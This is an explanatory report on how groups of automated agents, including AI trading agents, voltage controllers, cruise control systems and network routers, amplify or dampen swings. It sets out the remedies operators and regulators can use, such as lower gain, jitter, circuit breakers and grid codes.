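Kohli used a simulation to test which safeguards work in a market where AI agents manage many people's savings. The agents trade 20 shares for clients, with daily returns resampled from 1990 to 2022. A few model providers supply the agents' views about which shares to buy. Automated risk rules that do not depend on the provider then set how much each agent holds. Half the agents sell when markets become more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings after a loss of 15%. The agents follow programmed rules and are not language models, but Kohli set the similarity of their views to match measurements on real models.

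The main outcome is how far the agents' own trading pushes the whole market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The drop was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market and 1.4% when they managed 5%. Overall volatility barely changed, even when they managed 15%. Kohli then tried several safeguards with the agents' share at 5%.

| Safeguard | Change in the worst-case fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | +0.2% (within ±5%, so no clear effect) |
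| Large random variation added to each agent's views | +12% |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% |
| Limit on the agents' daily trading after heavy trading | −35% |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The three measures together had no measurable cost to clients, and the trading limit applied on 0.7% of days, compared with 14.6% when it was used alone.

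Kohli also ran a simplified mathematical analysis, which suggested that spreading trades would be the better remedy for rules that react to volatility but would not help with rules that react to losses. The full simulation found the reverse. When every agent reacted to volatility, giving agents different settings cut the worst-case fall by 65%, compared with 19% for spreading trades. When every agent reacted to losses, spreading trades cut it by 34%, compared with a statistically unclear 8% for different settings. The simplified analysis had left out that volatility in the outside world triggers many agents at once, and that prices recover between trades. Operators therefore have a reason to run the simulation even when a formula is available.

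Replaying past crashes gave mixed results. With the agents holding 10% of the market, the fall of 2020 would have been 8.6 percentage points deeper without the three safeguards and 2.5 points deeper with them, though the second figure is uncertain by about 2.5 points. The crash of 2008 would have been 1.5 points shallower, because the agents sold early and bought again before the lowest point. A tester who replayed only 2008 might conclude that the agents protect the market.

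These agents cause little feedback. The highest loop gain Kohli reports from the simulation is 0.06, which makes an initial price fall about 6% deeper. Most of the damage comes from many agents selling on the same signal, so this market would have looked safe if judged by loop gain alone.

### Whether different models protect a group

Running a group's members on different models may not make the group safer. Kohli's result for providers suggests this, and so does a measurement by Ross, So and colleagues (2026) in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each response that a sensible reaction to a wrong price would explain. The remaining parts were still correlated between models, more strongly among the more capable ones, and sharing a provider did not predict the correlation.

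The effect on a group follows from a short formula. If each model's remaining part has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average over N models has variance

(1 − ρ)·σ²/N + ρ·σ².

Only the first term shrinks as the group grows. Ross and colleagues measured a σ² of 0.021 and a second term of 0.010. Averaging over eight models therefore cuts the variance by 46%, and adding more similar models could cut it by at most about 52%.

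The researchers also simulated markets in which copies of a single language model traded beside random traders. The copies, which reasoned alike, pushed the price towards its true value, and adding more of them made the market more accurate. The researchers then gave every copy the same eight comments, all claiming that the true value was 25% to 30% lower than it appeared. When the market contained only these copies, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

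The correlation finding is weaker than it looks. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent, and at most four pairs can have shared a provider. With so few, a real provider effect could easily go unnoticed. Ross and colleagues also say that much of the similarity across models in their market simulation came from giving all agents the same starting portfolio. Agents with different portfolios would hit their limits at different times, whatever models they ran on. Kohli's simulation does not independently confirm the finding, because it uses Ross and colleagues' estimate of how similar the providers' views are.

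Other evidence favours diversity. In Johnson's experiment, identical learning agents could all move together, and they overloaded a scarce resource more often than learning agents built on different models. When seven agents formed groups, they typically split into two opposing blocks of three and a single agent. If each block acts as one, the variance of demand is proportional to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, against 7² = 49 for a herd of seven. Grouping lowered overload when capacity was scarce. With 15 agents, it cut overload by about 12 percentage points at a capacity of 6 but raised it by about 9 points at a capacity of 10.

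Kohli also found that provider diversity reduced the market's fall when one provider's model went wrong. Corrupted views from a provider with 80% of the agents pushed the market down by 1.05%, while the same fault in one of ten equal providers pushed it down by 0.19%. If the fault reached every provider, for example through a common news source, diversity made no difference.

The results fit together better if diversity means differences in what triggers the agents' actions. In Kohli's model, the risk rules trigger the selling, while the providers supply views that mostly move money from one share to another, so by construction changing providers cannot spread out the selling. Mixing providers might help if their models also wrote the risk rules. On the voltage line, acting at different times matters, but varying the gains has no effect if their sum stays the same. *Agentic AI Systems and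 Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly concludes that keeping the agents' environments independent prevents herding, where agents copy the crowd when their own evidence is thin, but using different models does not.

How strongly language models herd is also uncertain. The same paper reports a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee that repeated a test once done with finance professionals. The models herded less than the professionals, following their own information in 61% to 97% of cases, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals.

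An operator can find out whether varying the models or varying their settings stabilises its group by running three versions of the simulation. The first uses copies of one model with identical settings, the second uses different models with the same settings, and the third uses copies of one model with different settings and update times. If only the third version reduces the swings, buying models from several providers will not stabilise the group, though it may still be worth doing in case one provider fails.

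### What a simulation leaves out

The most important gap in these simulations is that an operator has copies of its own system but can only guess at the rules its rivals' systems follow. Using copies of its own system as rivals assumes that real rivals react the same way. Recorded market data show what real rivals did, but recorded rivals cannot react to the tested system. The best available option is probably to test against a range of invented rivals, including some that overreact and some that never change their price, and to report the worst result along with the typical one.

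The model of the environment is also a guess. In Kohli's main simulation, each additional order moves prices less than the one before, and quadrupling the agents' share of the market roughly doubles the worst-case fall. In a variant where prices move in proportion to orders and every agent runs the risk rules, the same increase in share more than triples the worst-case fall, from 3.1% to 10.5%. Kohli had good evidence for the price assumption in the main simulation, but many operators will have none for their own market, so they should run both versions.

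Rare conditions are hard to include in a simulation because nobody has data on them. Resampling 33 years of returns can rearrange past crashes but cannot produce a new kind. Even a mild change can upset a system that has learned from a narrow range of conditions. Lotfi and colleagues raised both grid prices by 7 cents after their simple learners had settled. The learners had matched the language-model agents until then, but they kept bidding as before and did worse than agents that bid at random. The language-model agents coped well with the change, but they were also the ones whose prices kept climbing.

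Test results also apply only to the versions tested. Mori and Johnson used models as old as GPT-3.5, and the providers have since released several generations. Operators therefore need to repeat a group test after every change to a model, a prompt or a risk rule, including any rivals' changes they learn about. With small models, this takes little computing time. One full run of Johnson's experiments took about 90 minutes on a single graphics processor.

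## Settings an operator can choose for its own system

When a group test shows growing swings, an operator can usually change only its own system. Six settings are worth trying, roughly in this order: lower gain, a dead band, a cap on each change, a wait before reversing, spreading actions over time, and random timing. The table shows what happens to a 10-volt disturbance if all seven voltage controllers, each removing 30% of the deviation, adopt the same setting.

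| Setting | Deviation at steps 1 to 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11, 12.1, −13.3, 14.6 | growing swing |
| Gain cut from 0.3 to 0.1 | 3, 0.9, 0.27, 0.08 | smooth return |
| Dead band of 2 volts | −6.8, 3.3, 0.6, 0.6 | stops near the target |
| Cap of 1 volt per controller | 3, −3.3, 3.6, −3.4 | constant swing |
| One step's wait before reversing | −11, −11, 12.1, 12.1 | growing swing, half as fast |
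| Acting in turn on fresh readings | 0.82, 0.07, 0.01, 0.00 | smooth return |

In the last row, one step is a full round in which each controller acts once.

### Lower gain, dead bands and caps

Lowering the gain k is the simplest change. At k = 0.1, a group of up to nineteen controllers is stable, compared with six at k = 0.3. If the readings are one step old, the limit at k = 0.1 falls to nine. An operator who doesn't know how many controllers are present can set k to 1/N, where N is the largest number there might be. With fresh readings, the group then never overshoots.

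A lower gain corrects deviations more slowly. One controller alone needs about seven steps to halve a deviation at k = 0.1, compared with two at k = 0.3. If something keeps pushing the line up by 1 volt per step, the line settles 10 volts too high at k = 0.1 and 3.3 volts too high at k = 0.3. Too low a gain therefore shows up as a deviation that stays on one side of the target.

Sometimes the system that has to slow down gains nothing from doing so. *Interaction* gives an example with two loops in which, after decoupling, only the second disturbs the first. Keeping that disturbance below a chosen limit of 0.5 requires an integral gain of at most 0.23 in the second loop. The second loop then takes about four time units to respond, although nothing in the loop itself requires it to be so slow. The limit on the gain was also cautious, since the largest disturbance was 0.26.

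A system with a dead band ignores deviations below a threshold, which prevents it from reacting to noise. The controllers in the table correct only the part of the deviation that exceeds 2 volts. A group of seven is stable after any disturbance smaller than 42 volts, but larger disturbances still grow. If the controllers instead corrected the whole deviation as soon as it passed 2 volts, any disturbance above 2 volts would grow. A group with a dead band can therefore look stable for months until a large shock arrives. The dead band can also leave a lasting error of up to its width.

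A dead band can also act like a delay. In the market where three sellers charged between 95 and 104 and every customer switched daily, suppose the buyers' agents switch only to save more than 10. Customers then move six times in 15 days instead of every day, but the price range widens to 89 to 110, the same as when customer numbers reached the sellers a day late.

A cap limits how far a system can move the shared variable in one step. It limits the damage from instability but doesn't make the group stable. Seven controllers that can each move the line by 1 volt per step swing it by about 3.5 volts either way, which is half of their combined limit. The sign of failure is a regular swing of constant size with every system at its cap. A cap also slows recovery from a large shock. A single controller with the 1-volt cap takes more than 40 steps to remove a 50-volt deviation.

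### Waiting, spreading and random timing

Waiting before reversing a decision helps when old data cause the swings, because the effect of a system's last action has time to show up in the data. The four controllers that became unstable when their readings were one step old will settle if each skips a step after acting. The next reading then includes the result of the action, and the deviation goes from 10 to −2 to 0.4. Waiting does not help the seven controllers in the table, whose readings are already fresh. It only slows their swings, which can mislead an operator into thinking the problem has shrunk.

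Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many servers, has an autoscaler that adds and removes copies of a program as load changes. The autoscaler combines a dead band, a cap and a wait. By default it checks the load every 15 seconds and does nothing if the load per copy is within 10% of the target. Otherwise it calculates the number of copies that would bring the load back to target, which amounts to a gain of 1. In any 15 seconds it can at most double the number of copies or add four, whichever is more. It adds copies immediately, but when removing them it goes no lower than the highest number it calculated in the previous five minutes.

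This asymmetry makes sense because too few copies cause failures, while too many only cost money. The operator pays for up to five minutes of idle capacity after each peak. If peaks come every four minutes, the autoscaler never removes the extra copies. If they come every six minutes, it may remove them just before it needs them again, so if the time between peaks is slightly longer than the waiting time, the wait is probably too short. The high gain is also a risk. If two such autoscalers respond to the same response time, one by adding web servers and the other by adding database copies, they could correct the same problem twice.

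Operators of learned agents can train them to switch actions less often instead of writing a rule that makes them wait before switching. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) did this with agents in simulated driving and Atari games, and measured the result as action switches divided by steps, averaged over 20 episodes. An operator can calculate the same ratio from ordinary logs. A low ratio alone does not show that the group is stable, because a group can swing slowly with few switches.

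Spreading actions over time removes the cause of the overshoot. If seven controllers act in turn, about 8% of a deviation remains after one round. They can also act in two groups, and if four act first and the other three act after a new reading, 2% remains. Moving even one controller to a different time stabilises the group. The other six multiply the deviation by −0.8 and the seventh then multiplies it by 0.7, which gives −0.56 per round.

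Spreading a correction over several steps helps only if the controllers take a new reading before each step. Suppose each of the seven controllers splits its correction into three parts. If each reads the voltage before every part and removes 10% of the deviation, the deviation goes from 10 volts to 3, 0.9 and 0.27. If each reads the voltage once and then removes 3 volts in three equal parts, the deviation goes from 10 volts to 3, −4 and −11. Spreading therefore requires more waiting and more frequent measurement, and it fails when the controllers' clocks drift back into sync or the meter refreshes only once per round.

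Random timing, which engineers call jitter, has much the same effect, and nobody has to keep the controllers in order. Suppose each of the seven controllers chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to act in the first or second half of each round, and those in the second half act on a new reading. The deviation grows only when all seven choose the same half, which happens in one round out of 64 on average, and it then grows by 10%. In all other rounds it shrinks by at least 44%.

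Jitter matters most for retries. Suppose 1,000 programs send a request at once to a server that accepts 100 per second and rejects the rest. The programs use exponential backoff, a common method that doubles the wait after each failure, so they wait 1 second, then 2, then 4, and so on. Without jitter, the rejected programs all retry together, the server accepts 100 each time, and the last 100 succeed after 511 seconds. If the 900 rejected programs each retried at a random moment in the next 16 seconds, about 56 requests would arrive per second and nearly all would succeed at the first retry. In 2015, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon, published a simulation in which 100 clients competed to update one database record. Adding jitter to exponential backoff more than halved the number of calls.

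Jitter lengthens the average wait and makes faults harder to reproduce. It fails when a shared trigger, such as a task scheduled on the hour, synchronises the systems again. The request log then shows spikes at regular times.

### The slope and speed of solar inverters

Solar inverters convert the current from solar panels for the grid. Many also help control the voltage by absorbing or supplying reactive power, which carries no net energy. All the inverters on a line react to much the same voltage, like the controllers in the example.

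The US standard for connecting inverters to the grid, IEEE 1547-2018, sets a default voltage response for inverters in areas with a lot of solar power. An inverter does nothing while the voltage is within 2% of its nominal value. As the voltage rises further, the inverter absorbs more reactive power, reaching 44% of its rated capacity at 8% above nominal. The grid operator can specify a curve up to three times as steep. The standard also sets the time an inverter takes to complete 90% of its response, which is 5 seconds by default and can range from 1 to 90 seconds.

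In a simplified calculation, stability depends on both the slope of the inverters' curves and the speed of their response. Let G be the number of volts by which the inverters together, once they have fully responded, lower the line for each volt above the dead band. If the line would be 4% above the dead band without their response, it settles at 4/(1 + G) percent above it, so G = 1 halves the excess. Suppose every inverter reads the voltage once a second and moves its output a fraction α of the way to the value on its curve. The remaining error is then multiplied by 1 − α(1 + G) every second, so the group is stable only if α(1 + G) is below 2.

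| Time for 90% of the response | Fraction per second (α) | Largest stable G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| 5 seconds | 0.37 | 4.4 |
| 90 seconds | 0.025 | 78 |

A line with G = 1 on the default slope has G = 3 on the steepest slope, which is stable with a 5-second response time but not with a 1-second one. G also doubles if homeowners double the number of inverters, even if no settings change. The model leaves out measurement delays, which lower the stability limits. A slow response is very safe, but the voltage visibly stays too high for longer when sunshine suddenly returns after a cloud. Too steep a slope or too fast a response shows up as rapid flicker.

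### Cruise control that amplifies braking

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen time gap behind the car ahead. Each car reacts to the one in front, so cars on a busy road form a chain. The chain is string stable if a slowdown shrinks as it passes from car to car. If the slowdown grows instead, light braking at the front can cause a traffic jam further back.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. Each car followed a lead car through planned speed changes, and the tests covered more than 1,200 miles in total. The researchers fitted a mathematical model to each car and found that all seven amplified speed changes at both the shortest and the longest gap settings.

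Seven identical cars then followed a lead car in a line at 50 mph, each on the shortest gap setting. The lead car slowed by 6 mph. Every car braked harder than the one before, and the last slowed by 25 mph. This was below the minimum speed for its cruise control, which switched off and returned control to the driver. On average, each car enlarged the slowdown by about 23%. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow by only about 17 mph, so two-car tests alone would have understated the problem.

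In the fitted model, a car accelerates according to two errors. One is the difference between its actual gap and its desired gap, multiplied by k₁. The other is the difference between the lead car's speed and its own, multiplied by k₂. If T is the time gap and the sensors have no delay, the chain is string stable when

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2.

Delay makes the requirement stricter. The fitted values give between 0.30 and 0.90 for the 14 combinations of car and setting, so none is close to meeting it. Every model had a higher value at the longer gap. This helps to reconcile the result with *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025), which reviews later experiments and reports instability at short time gaps but more stability at longer ones. The gap settings on the seven cars were probably too short for cars that react so weakly.

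A longer gap reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. With the fitted values for the car in the platoon test, and cars 5 metres long, one lane at 50 mph carries about 2,600 cars per hour at the shortest setting and about 1,400 at the longest. With the reactions it has at the longest setting, that car would need a gap of about 5 seconds for string stability even without delay, and the lane would then carry about 650 cars per hour. The trade-off was also poor in the road tests of *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments* (2020), where traffic flow at the longest setting was lower than even the disturbed flow at the shortest setting.

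Lower gain would not help here, because at the longest gap the same car would need a k₂ of at least 0.47, almost three times its fitted value. A car that responds weakly to the speed of the car ahead lets the gap shrink and then has to brake harder. An operator should therefore work out which gain to lower before lowering any. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) proposes varying the gap instead, keeping it short in steady traffic and letting it widen during a disturbance.

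Gunter and colleagues caution that the commercial systems may still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do, which they did not test.

### The Nashville trial

With a few well-chosen settings, some cars might calm all the traffic around them. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), 21 or 22 cars drove around a single-lane ring 260 metres in circumference until a stop-and-go wave formed, and then one controlled car damped it. In November 2022, the CIRCLES Consortium, a research group, tried the idea with 100 controlled cars during the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville.

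*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a central planner that sent target speeds to the cars, and a controller in each car that adjusted its cruise control settings. Part of the planner's traffic data came from a commercial service and was about three minutes old. A traffic wave moving backwards at 12 mph travels 0.6 miles in that time, so the planner had to correct for the delay. The cars' reports arrived every second with almost no delay.

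Most of the cars ran a controller that the team had trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with one controlled car at a time between a recorded human driver and simulated followers. The reward favoured low fuel use by the car and those behind it, and penalised large gaps because otherwise the best way to save fuel would have been to stop. The controller did not learn on the road, though the team changed its software between days. The team also limited the speed setting to at most 5 mph above or 15 mph below the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph.

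*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations of a cautious car controller designed for slow traffic. On a free-flowing road, it raised fuel economy from 36.9 to 49.2 miles per gallon but cut average speed by 28%. The team therefore combined it with a second controller for higher speeds, and the combination left free-flowing traffic almost unchanged. In one simulated run with congestion, controlling 4% of the cars improved fuel economy by 9.1%.

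The results on the road are encouraging but much less certain. Jang and colleagues used 276 roadside cameras to track every vehicle on a 4.2-mile stretch and compared vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active controlled car. Vehicles close behind one had less variable speeds and lower estimated fuel use. A combined measure of the spread in speeds and accelerations was 10.2 for vehicles within 300 metres and 14.4 for those between 300 and 600 metres.

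This comparison does not show what traffic would have done without the controlled cars. Traffic differs too much from day to day to compare whole days, and the one day without any controlled cars had bad weather. The controlled cars also slowed down to open gaps, which slowed the vehicles close behind them. The team assigned the controlled cars to particular lanes, so some of the difference may come from the lanes. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

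Lee and colleagues found that traffic waves shrank where cars with active controllers drove through them and grew where the controllers were off, but the waves did not disappear. The researchers picked these individual observations out of a large dataset. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer local effect from the same trial. A single controlled car in one of the four lanes reduced the swings in speed over time and the differences in speed between vehicles.

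Later data could help establish what normal traffic on this road looks like. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories from nine weeks of morning traffic there in 2024. However, it estimates how much smoothing could reduce emissions, not how much controlled cars have reduced them.

The trial also shows how easily a shared service can fail. On the fourth day, the planner's server responded slowly or not at all because the work required by its main database query had grown exponentially. The team fixed this by running the query periodically and storing the result for all the cars, which made responses more than 100 times as fast.

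### What caution costs a firm that adopts it alone

When a driver leaves a longer gap, the car behind benefits, but the driver arrives later and other drivers cut in. Even in a trial with hired and trained drivers, the controllers were active only 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% the next day. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to drivers becoming more comfortable with the automation and to more reliable communication. Ordinary drivers, without pay or training, would have less reason to accept a system that slows them down.

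The same problem arises with the voltage controllers. Suppose seven firms each own one controller with a gain of 0.3, and the grid pays them according to their share of the total correction. If one firm cuts its gain to 0.1, the group gain falls from 2.1 to 1.9 and the swings die out. That firm's share of the payments drops from 14.3% to 5.3%, while each of the others now gets 15.8%, so every firm would rather have another make the cut. If one of the others then raises its gain to 0.5, the group becomes unstable again, and the first firm has given up income without keeping the group stable.

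Slow systems can lose directly to fast ones. Suppose a seller loses 150 customers a day whenever a rival undercuts it by €1, and its pricing agent waits five days before following a price change. The seller then loses 750 sales each time the rival makes such a cut. In the retry example, a program that ignores backoff and tries ten times a second will take places that waiting programs would have used. Waiting doesn't help a system if no others wait, and if all the others wait, it does best by not waiting. Competition therefore tends to push gains up and waiting times down, even if every firm would be better off in a calmer market.

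Some settings avoid this problem. Moving one of the seven controllers to a different time has little downside for its owner and is enough to stabilise the group. Random timing also has little downside, unless the first system to act wins, as when traders compete for one order. An operator can also justify more caution when it bears much of the damage itself. If one firm owns four of the seven controllers, it can cut their gains to 0.2 and bring the group gain down to 1.7. Its share of the payments falls only from 57% to 47%, and it avoids swings that would hit its own equipment hardest.

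A firm that runs all the systems can choose the settings that work best for the group. When many firms share the market, a firm whose caution mainly benefits others will probably be cautious only if a rule requires the same of its rivals.

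## Rules the operator of the market or network can impose

A rule that binds every participant removes the penalty for being the only cautious one. If the grid operator tells all seven voltage controllers to cut their gain to 0.14, the group gain falls to 0.98, a 10-volt disturbance nearly disappears in one step, and each firm still earns a seventh of the payments. No single firm could have calculated the 0.14 figure, but the operator can, and it can recalculate when an eighth controller joins. If a small test change makes the voltage overshoot, the operator also learns that at least one controller is correcting too much, but not which one.

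The operator also controls the readings that everyone acts on and when their actions take effect. Changing the readings alone can be enough to stabilize the system, as it was in an early computer network.

### The ARPANET's swinging traffic

From 1979, each node of the ARPANET, the US research network that preceded the internet, measured the average delay on its outgoing links over ten seconds and reported it to all the others. Every node then sent its traffic by the path with the lowest total delay. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) explains why this failed under heavy load. All the nodes received the same reports, so they moved their traffic off a congested link at about the same time. Its reported delay then fell, and they all moved their traffic back. Where two links joined two regions, one could be overloaded while the other was nearly idle.

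Reported costs also varied far too much. A busy slow link could report a cost 127 times that of an idle fast one, so traffic would take very long detours to avoid it.

After the revision of July 1987, nodes still measured delay but no longer reported it directly. They converted it into an estimate of how full the link was, averaged this with earlier estimates, and reported the result in hops, where one hop is roughly the value for an idle link. The value for a full link could be at most about three times its idle value, and reported values could change by only about half a hop at a time.

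An invented example shows what the two limits do. Ten equal traffic flows fill a link. The alternative path is one hop longer for two of the flows, two hops longer for three, and four hops longer for five. Under the old rule, the link reports a cost of 10 when full and 1 when empty. Under the new rule, the cost stays at 1 until the link is half full and then rises evenly to 3.

| Report | Old rule: reported cost | Flows left on the link | New rule: reported cost | Flows left on the link |
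|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 2.2 | 8 |

Under the new rule, only the two flows with a short detour ever leave, and they stay away because the link still costs more than their detour. The cap lowers the group gain by reducing the number of flows that can react. The limit on each step gives the effect of the first moves time to show.

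Khanna and Zinky reported that round-trip delay fell by 46% between May and August 1987, although traffic grew by 13%. They compared two periods, so other changes in the network may have contributed, but the effect is large and the mechanism is clear. The fix worked because one company could change the software on every node. If a single node had reported its congested links more cautiously, it would have attracted more traffic to them.

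This remedy leaves some flows on a crowded link while a longer path has room. Most routers inside today's networks avoid the problem by using fixed link costs that an administrator sets, which removes the feedback loop.

### Trading halts and price bands

A circuit breaker pauses or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. US stock markets have two kinds. The market-wide one measures how far the S&P 500 share index has fallen since the previous day's close. The other, limit up-limit down, sets a price band for each share, centred on its average price over the last five minutes.

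| US rule | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | Index down 7% | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| Market-wide, level 2 | Index down 13% | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| Market-wide, level 3 | Index down 20% | Market closes for the day |
| Price band, large companies' shares | 5% from the recent average | No trades outside the band; a 5-minute pause if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds |
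| Price band, most other shares | 10% from the recent average | The same |

The bands are wider for shares priced at $3 or less, and for many shares near the close.

A halt does not change the group gain. If the voltage operator stops all seven original controllers once the deviation passes 15 volts, the halt comes at the fifth step, when the line is 16.1 volts too low, and the line stays there during the pause. If the controllers then restart together with the same settings, the swings resume where they left off. If they restart one after another, each using a fresh reading, the first round reduces the deviation to 1.3 volts. So a halt helps only if something changes during the pause. In a share market, buyers may arrive, people may check whether news is true, and firms may switch off a faulty program.

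### What the halts have done

The best-known successful trading halt is the five-second pause in futures trading that ended the steepest part of the 2010 flash crash. Longer halts have had mixed results.

The main worry is that the prospect of a halt can cause the fall in price that the halt is meant to contain. Traders who fear they will be unable to sell later will sell now, which pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models it mathematically. In the model, volatility and trading rise sharply as the price nears the threshold, and the market becomes more likely to reach the threshold than it would be without the breaker.

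On 1 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker on the CSI 300 index that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January, it hit 5% at 9:42 a.m., trading resumed at 9:57, and the index reached 7% about two minutes later, which closed the market. The regulator suspended the rule from the following day.

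The Chinese thresholds were close to ordinary movements. The standard deviation of the index's daily moves was roughly 2.5% in 2015, so the 5% threshold was only about two standard deviations away. The S&P 500 typically moves closer to 1% a day, and its first threshold is 7%. The gap between the thresholds also seems to matter.

| Event | First halt | Next threshold | What happened after trading resumed |
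|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 27 October 1997 | Down 4.5% | Down 7.1%, closing the market | Reached in about 25 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | Down 5% | Down 7%, closing the market | Reached within minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | Down 5% | Down 7%, closing the market | Reached in about 2 minutes |
| US, four days in March 2020 | Down 7% | Down 13%, a second 15-minute halt | Never reached |

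In the first three cases, a further fall of 2 to 3 percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so traders had a strong reason to act quickly. In March 2020, the next threshold was 6 points away and would have brought only another short pause. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004), who studied the 1997 halt, found signs that traders had brought their trades forward. A working group of US exchanges and trading firms concluded that the 2020 halts had calmed the market without doing harm. However, some of the group's members run the mechanism, and on 16 March the index still closed 12% down, one point short of the next threshold. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody can know how these days would have gone without the breaker.

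Halts on single shares can also interfere with one another. On the morning of 24 August 2015, price bands halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other, but they could not do this reliably while either was halted. With this correcting feedback interrupted, some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

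### Deliberate delays and batch auctions

An operator can slow participants down instead of stopping them, but the effect depends on the kind of delay. If every correction takes effect late, the systems are effectively acting on old readings, which can make a stable group unstable. Making the systems wait longer between decisions, and take a new reading before each one, generally helps or does no harm.

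The stock exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, using a long coil of optical fibre. This speed bump gives the exchange time to update certain waiting orders before a faster trader exploits their outdated prices. The delay is too short to affect price swings that last minutes, so it is not evidence that speed bumps calm markets.

In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders over a short interval and executes them together at one price. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes this for shares. It examines two securities that track the same index, so their prices should move together. Gaps between the two prices lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit from each gap hardly changed. Traders were spending heavily only to be first. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, a trader who is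 0.1 milliseconds faster gains an advantage only if news arrives in the last moments of the interval, which happens about once in a thousand intervals.

Batching can also remove a feedback loop. In the electricity market with real-time prices, swings arose because the operator had to guess how much customers would buy at the next price. If customers' agents instead submitted the quantity they wanted at each price, the operator could find the balancing price without guessing. This works only for agents that can state their demand in advance, and it would not stop them from all changing their bids between auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange used batch auctions for years but moved to continuous trading in March 2020, so batching is not clearly established as the better design.

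For ordinary goods, the equivalent is a limit on how often a price may change. Austrian petrol stations may raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. Western Australia requires stations to announce the next day's price and hold it for 24 hours. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) studied 15 years of prices there and found that the market leader, BP, used predictable price changes to establish a weekly pattern that rivals followed, and that margins rose. The rule slowed price changes and made them visible, which also made them easier to coordinate. A similar rule for pricing agents could have the same effect.

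### What a grid demands before connection

A power grid operator can set conditions that a device must meet before it connects, which is easier than correcting the device's behavior afterwards. These conditions, called connection codes, can limit how fast a plant changes its output and govern how it responds to the grid. For example, Puerto Rico's utility required new solar and wind plants to limit changes in their output to 10% of capacity per minute, and in practice developers had to buy batteries to comply.

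A badly written grid code can make the devices it governs all react at once. Europe's grid runs at 50 Hz, and the frequency rises above that when power plants produce too much. A former German rule required small solar systems to disconnect immediately when the frequency passed 50.2 Hz. This was harmless when there were few systems, but by 2011 there were so many that, on a sunny day, their disconnection could have removed more than the 3,000 megawatts that continental Europe keeps as its fastest reserve. From 2012, Germany made the owners of some 300,000 systems change their settings. Newer systems reduce their output gradually, by 40% for each hertz above 50.2.

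With 10,000 megawatts of solar power running, a frequency of 50.21 Hz would have shut off all of it under the old rule. Under the new rule, the grid loses 40 megawatts. Each system still reacts to the same reading, but its response is now proportional, with a slope set by the grid code.

The US inverter standard, IEEE 1547-2018, has rules to keep thousands of devices from reconnecting at once after a blackout. By default, an inverter waits five minutes after the voltage recovers and then raises its output over another five. Small systems may instead reconnect after a random delay. Computer programs spread out their retries with the same technique, called jitter, but inverter owners cannot opt out of the standard if their state or utility has adopted it. Elsewhere, the standard is not binding.

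Grid codes have focused more on power producers than on consumers. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips. About 60 data centres switched to backup power, removing roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid within moments. Many had equipment set to disconnect after several dips in a short time. Each owner had protected its servers sensibly, but together they nearly left the grid with too much supply. Only the grid operator or a regulator could have required them to stay connected through such a fault or to disconnect at different thresholds.

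A grid code can also require too little response. During the blackout that struck Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, many Spanish solar and wind plants were following the rules while running on settings that tied their reactive power to their output, regardless of voltage. They therefore did nothing to hold the voltage down as it climbed. Spain changed the procedure weeks later.

### A slow controller above fast local ones

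Grids hold their frequency steady with two layers of control. In continental Europe's fast layer, plants and batteries each measure the frequency and respond in proportion to its deviation, without instructions. Together they deliver 3,000 megawatts within 30 seconds when the frequency is 0.2 Hz off target. If a plant producing 1,000 megawatts fails, the frequency therefore settles about 0.07 Hz low. It stays there because the local devices are deliberately not designed to remove the remaining error. If several devices all kept correcting, they could end up working against each other, like the two motors on one shaft.

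In the slow layer, a central controller in each area of the grid orders reserves to raise their output over about five minutes. This returns the frequency to 50 Hz and frees the fast reserve for the next failure.

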